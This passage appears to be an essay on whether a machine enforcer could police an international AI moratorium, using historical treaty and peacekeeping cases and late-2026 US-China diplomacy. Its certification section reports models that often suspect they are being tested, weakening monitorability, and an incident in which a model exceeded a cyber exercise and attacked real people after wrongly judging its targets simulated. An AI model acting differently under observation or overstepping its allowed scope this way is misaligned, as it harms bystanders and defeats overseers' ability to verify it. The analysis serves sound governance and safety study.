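In theory, Neyman's night watchman overcomes Acheson's objection that nobody could punish a great power without a world war. It would be stronger than any army, so *r* could be close to 1 even against the United States or China. But the great powers would first have to build it and accept its authority, and its ability to coerce them afterward would not give them a reason to agree. One reader doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort.

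A machine that only gave verdicts would be easier to accept, but it would depend on governments to act on them. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, the legal researcher Oscar Pearce draws lessons from the International Criminal Court for enforcing a limit on AI development. He warns that even a demanding enforcement system could be ineffective if it cannot compel third parties to cooperate, because the data centres, developers and companies behind a violation could be in different countries. The court faced this problem in 2024, when Mongolia, a member state, hosted Putin and did not carry out the court's warrant for his arrest.

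The transition to a machine enforcer would probably be more dangerous than the one Baruch proposed. Each stage of the 1946 plan would have left one side exposed for a while. A half-finished enforcer would be a superintelligence in somebody's data centre, not yet bound by the treaty, and whoever controlled it might no longer need the treaty. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that proposals that lock in one country's technological lead cannot be expected to look fair to its rivals.

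Those rivals might attack the project before it was finished, because a project to build a night watchman could look just like a bid for dominance from outside. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also in the review, propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it requires.

*Treaty-Following AI* identifies another commitment problem. The leading country might promise its rivals a share of AI's future benefits if they held back, but it would have less reason to keep the promise once they had fallen behind. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States asked the Soviet Union to accept a similar bargain.

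States could reduce the risk by starting small. They could first let a machine count AI chips or rule on minor disputes, then add duties in steps small enough that no state would gain much by withdrawing. The last step is hard to divide, however, because a machine that can defeat every army except the American one is an instrument of American policy until it can defeat that army too.

Legislatures would then have to approve the arrangement. In 1954 the French National Assembly refused to merge its army with those of five allies. If each country had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, a treaty among six would succeed 53 per cent of the time, and a treaty between two 81 per cent. That advantage comes from having fewer members, not from using a machine. Some French deputies disliked depending on an American commander, but Washington could at least replace him, whereas retiring Neyman's machine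 would take a consensus of the major powers. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that leaders will be used to relying on AI by then, which might win some votes, although relying on an adviser is very different from giving it an army.

### A force strong enough to rule

The loyalties that made national contingents unreliable also protected governments from the force. If a UN commander had ordered his battalions to overthrow a lawful government, many of their officers would have told their own governments. A human coup needs thousands of people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. Someone who captured a machine force might need to control only one system, and if the machine itself went wrong, there might be no human accomplices who could refuse to take part.

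Human forces are dangerous too. In April 1961, French paratroopers took part in an attempted coup in Algiers. Designers could give a machine narrower powers than any general has. They could separate the system that decides from the one that acts or, as a reader suggested, use several enforcers with separate territories, so that people who disliked theirs could move to another's. These precautions would help if a single system were faulty, but they would do little if all the systems had learned the same fault in training.

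The table assumes a machine that works as its designers intended.

| Obstacle | Case | Effect of a machine | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to risk soldiers | Rwanda, 1994 | Removes it against weak states | A strong state can still retaliate |
| Contingents loyal to their capitals | Article 43 talks, 1946 to 1948 | Reduces it | Developers and host countries could interfere |
| Slow deployment | Haiti, 2023 to 2025 | Reduces it | Political delays remain, with less time to catch mistakes |
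| Inspectors who learn too much | Dispute over retained weapons, 1961 | Reduces it | Checking the machine exposes AI secrets |
| Partial officials | The Congo, 1960 | Reduces it | Equal treatment can still have unequal effects |
| Who writes the rules, and with what votes | World federalist constitutions | Leaves it, or makes it worse | AI might help to find compromises |
| Great powers' refusal to be judged or coerced | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Leaves it | Coercion could work once they had consented |
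| Exposure during the transition | American and Soviet timetables, 1946 | Makes it worse | Small early steps would help |
| Domestic ratification | European Defence Community, 1954 | Leaves it | A treaty with fewer members is easier to pass |
| A force strong enough to rule | American peace force plan, 1962 | Makes it worse | Separate systems could check one another |

### Can anyone certify a machine?

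The best evidence on certification comes from AI companies and the outside bodies that check their work. In August 2026 the American company Anthropic published a *Risk Report* arguing in detail that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The *Risk Report* listed limitations to this case, including that the models might suspect a test more often than the company believed, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they became larger.

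METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An enforcer able to stop a great power's army would have to be safe because its makers had given it the right aims, not because its abilities were limited, and that is the part of the case METR found least convincing.

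Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could veto their review, although it made no redactions. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, which may be enough for a company's customers. But a government about to disarm would want to see the evidence, especially if a rival had built the machine.

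Good access does not guarantee agreement either. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, often tests new models before their release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected.

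A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The figure was 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

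A machine enforcer that suspected when it was being tested could be much harder to verify. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine fails in fewer than one crisis in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 simulated crises without a failure. If the machine always behaved well when it suspected a test, and suspected one in 96 per cent of simulations, only the other 4 per cent would provide useful evidence. Testers would then need about 75,000 simulations, and a real crisis might still differ from all of them.

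A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one run it tried to attack people outside the exercise by tampering with software supplied to them.

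Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. This is a serious concern for an enforcer that had practised on thousands of simulated invasions, because it might treat a real one as another simulation.

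On this evidence, nobody could have certified an armed machine enforcer at the end of 2026. Governments could more easily certify a machine that only counted missiles or chips, because they could check its counts at sites where they already knew the number.

### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

The United States and China were discussing AI by then, but not an authority over it. Their officials held talks on AI alongside trade negotiations that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September. In statements afterwards, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

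Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the summit produced no binding commitment on AI. Trump intended to leave regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Xi's position is hard to reconcile with a machine enforcer that no single government could switch off.

The US and Chinese governments used different words for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and calls it "super intelligence". According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Xi agreed to the new name, but the Chinese statement still referred to AI. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but in a treaty banning superintelligence, the meaning of the word would determine which machines were illegal.

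The US government preferred to let AI companies police themselves. On 29 September, six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as voluntary safety commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Anthropic said afterwards that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a critic's list that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Governments that also believe they can't ensure safety from second place have little incentive to be the first to accept limits.

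China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Within days, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The dialogue still went ahead, and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced its launch. The incident channel resembles the 1963 Moscow-Washington hotline, which the superpowers could set up without agreeing on inspectors, judges or a peace force.
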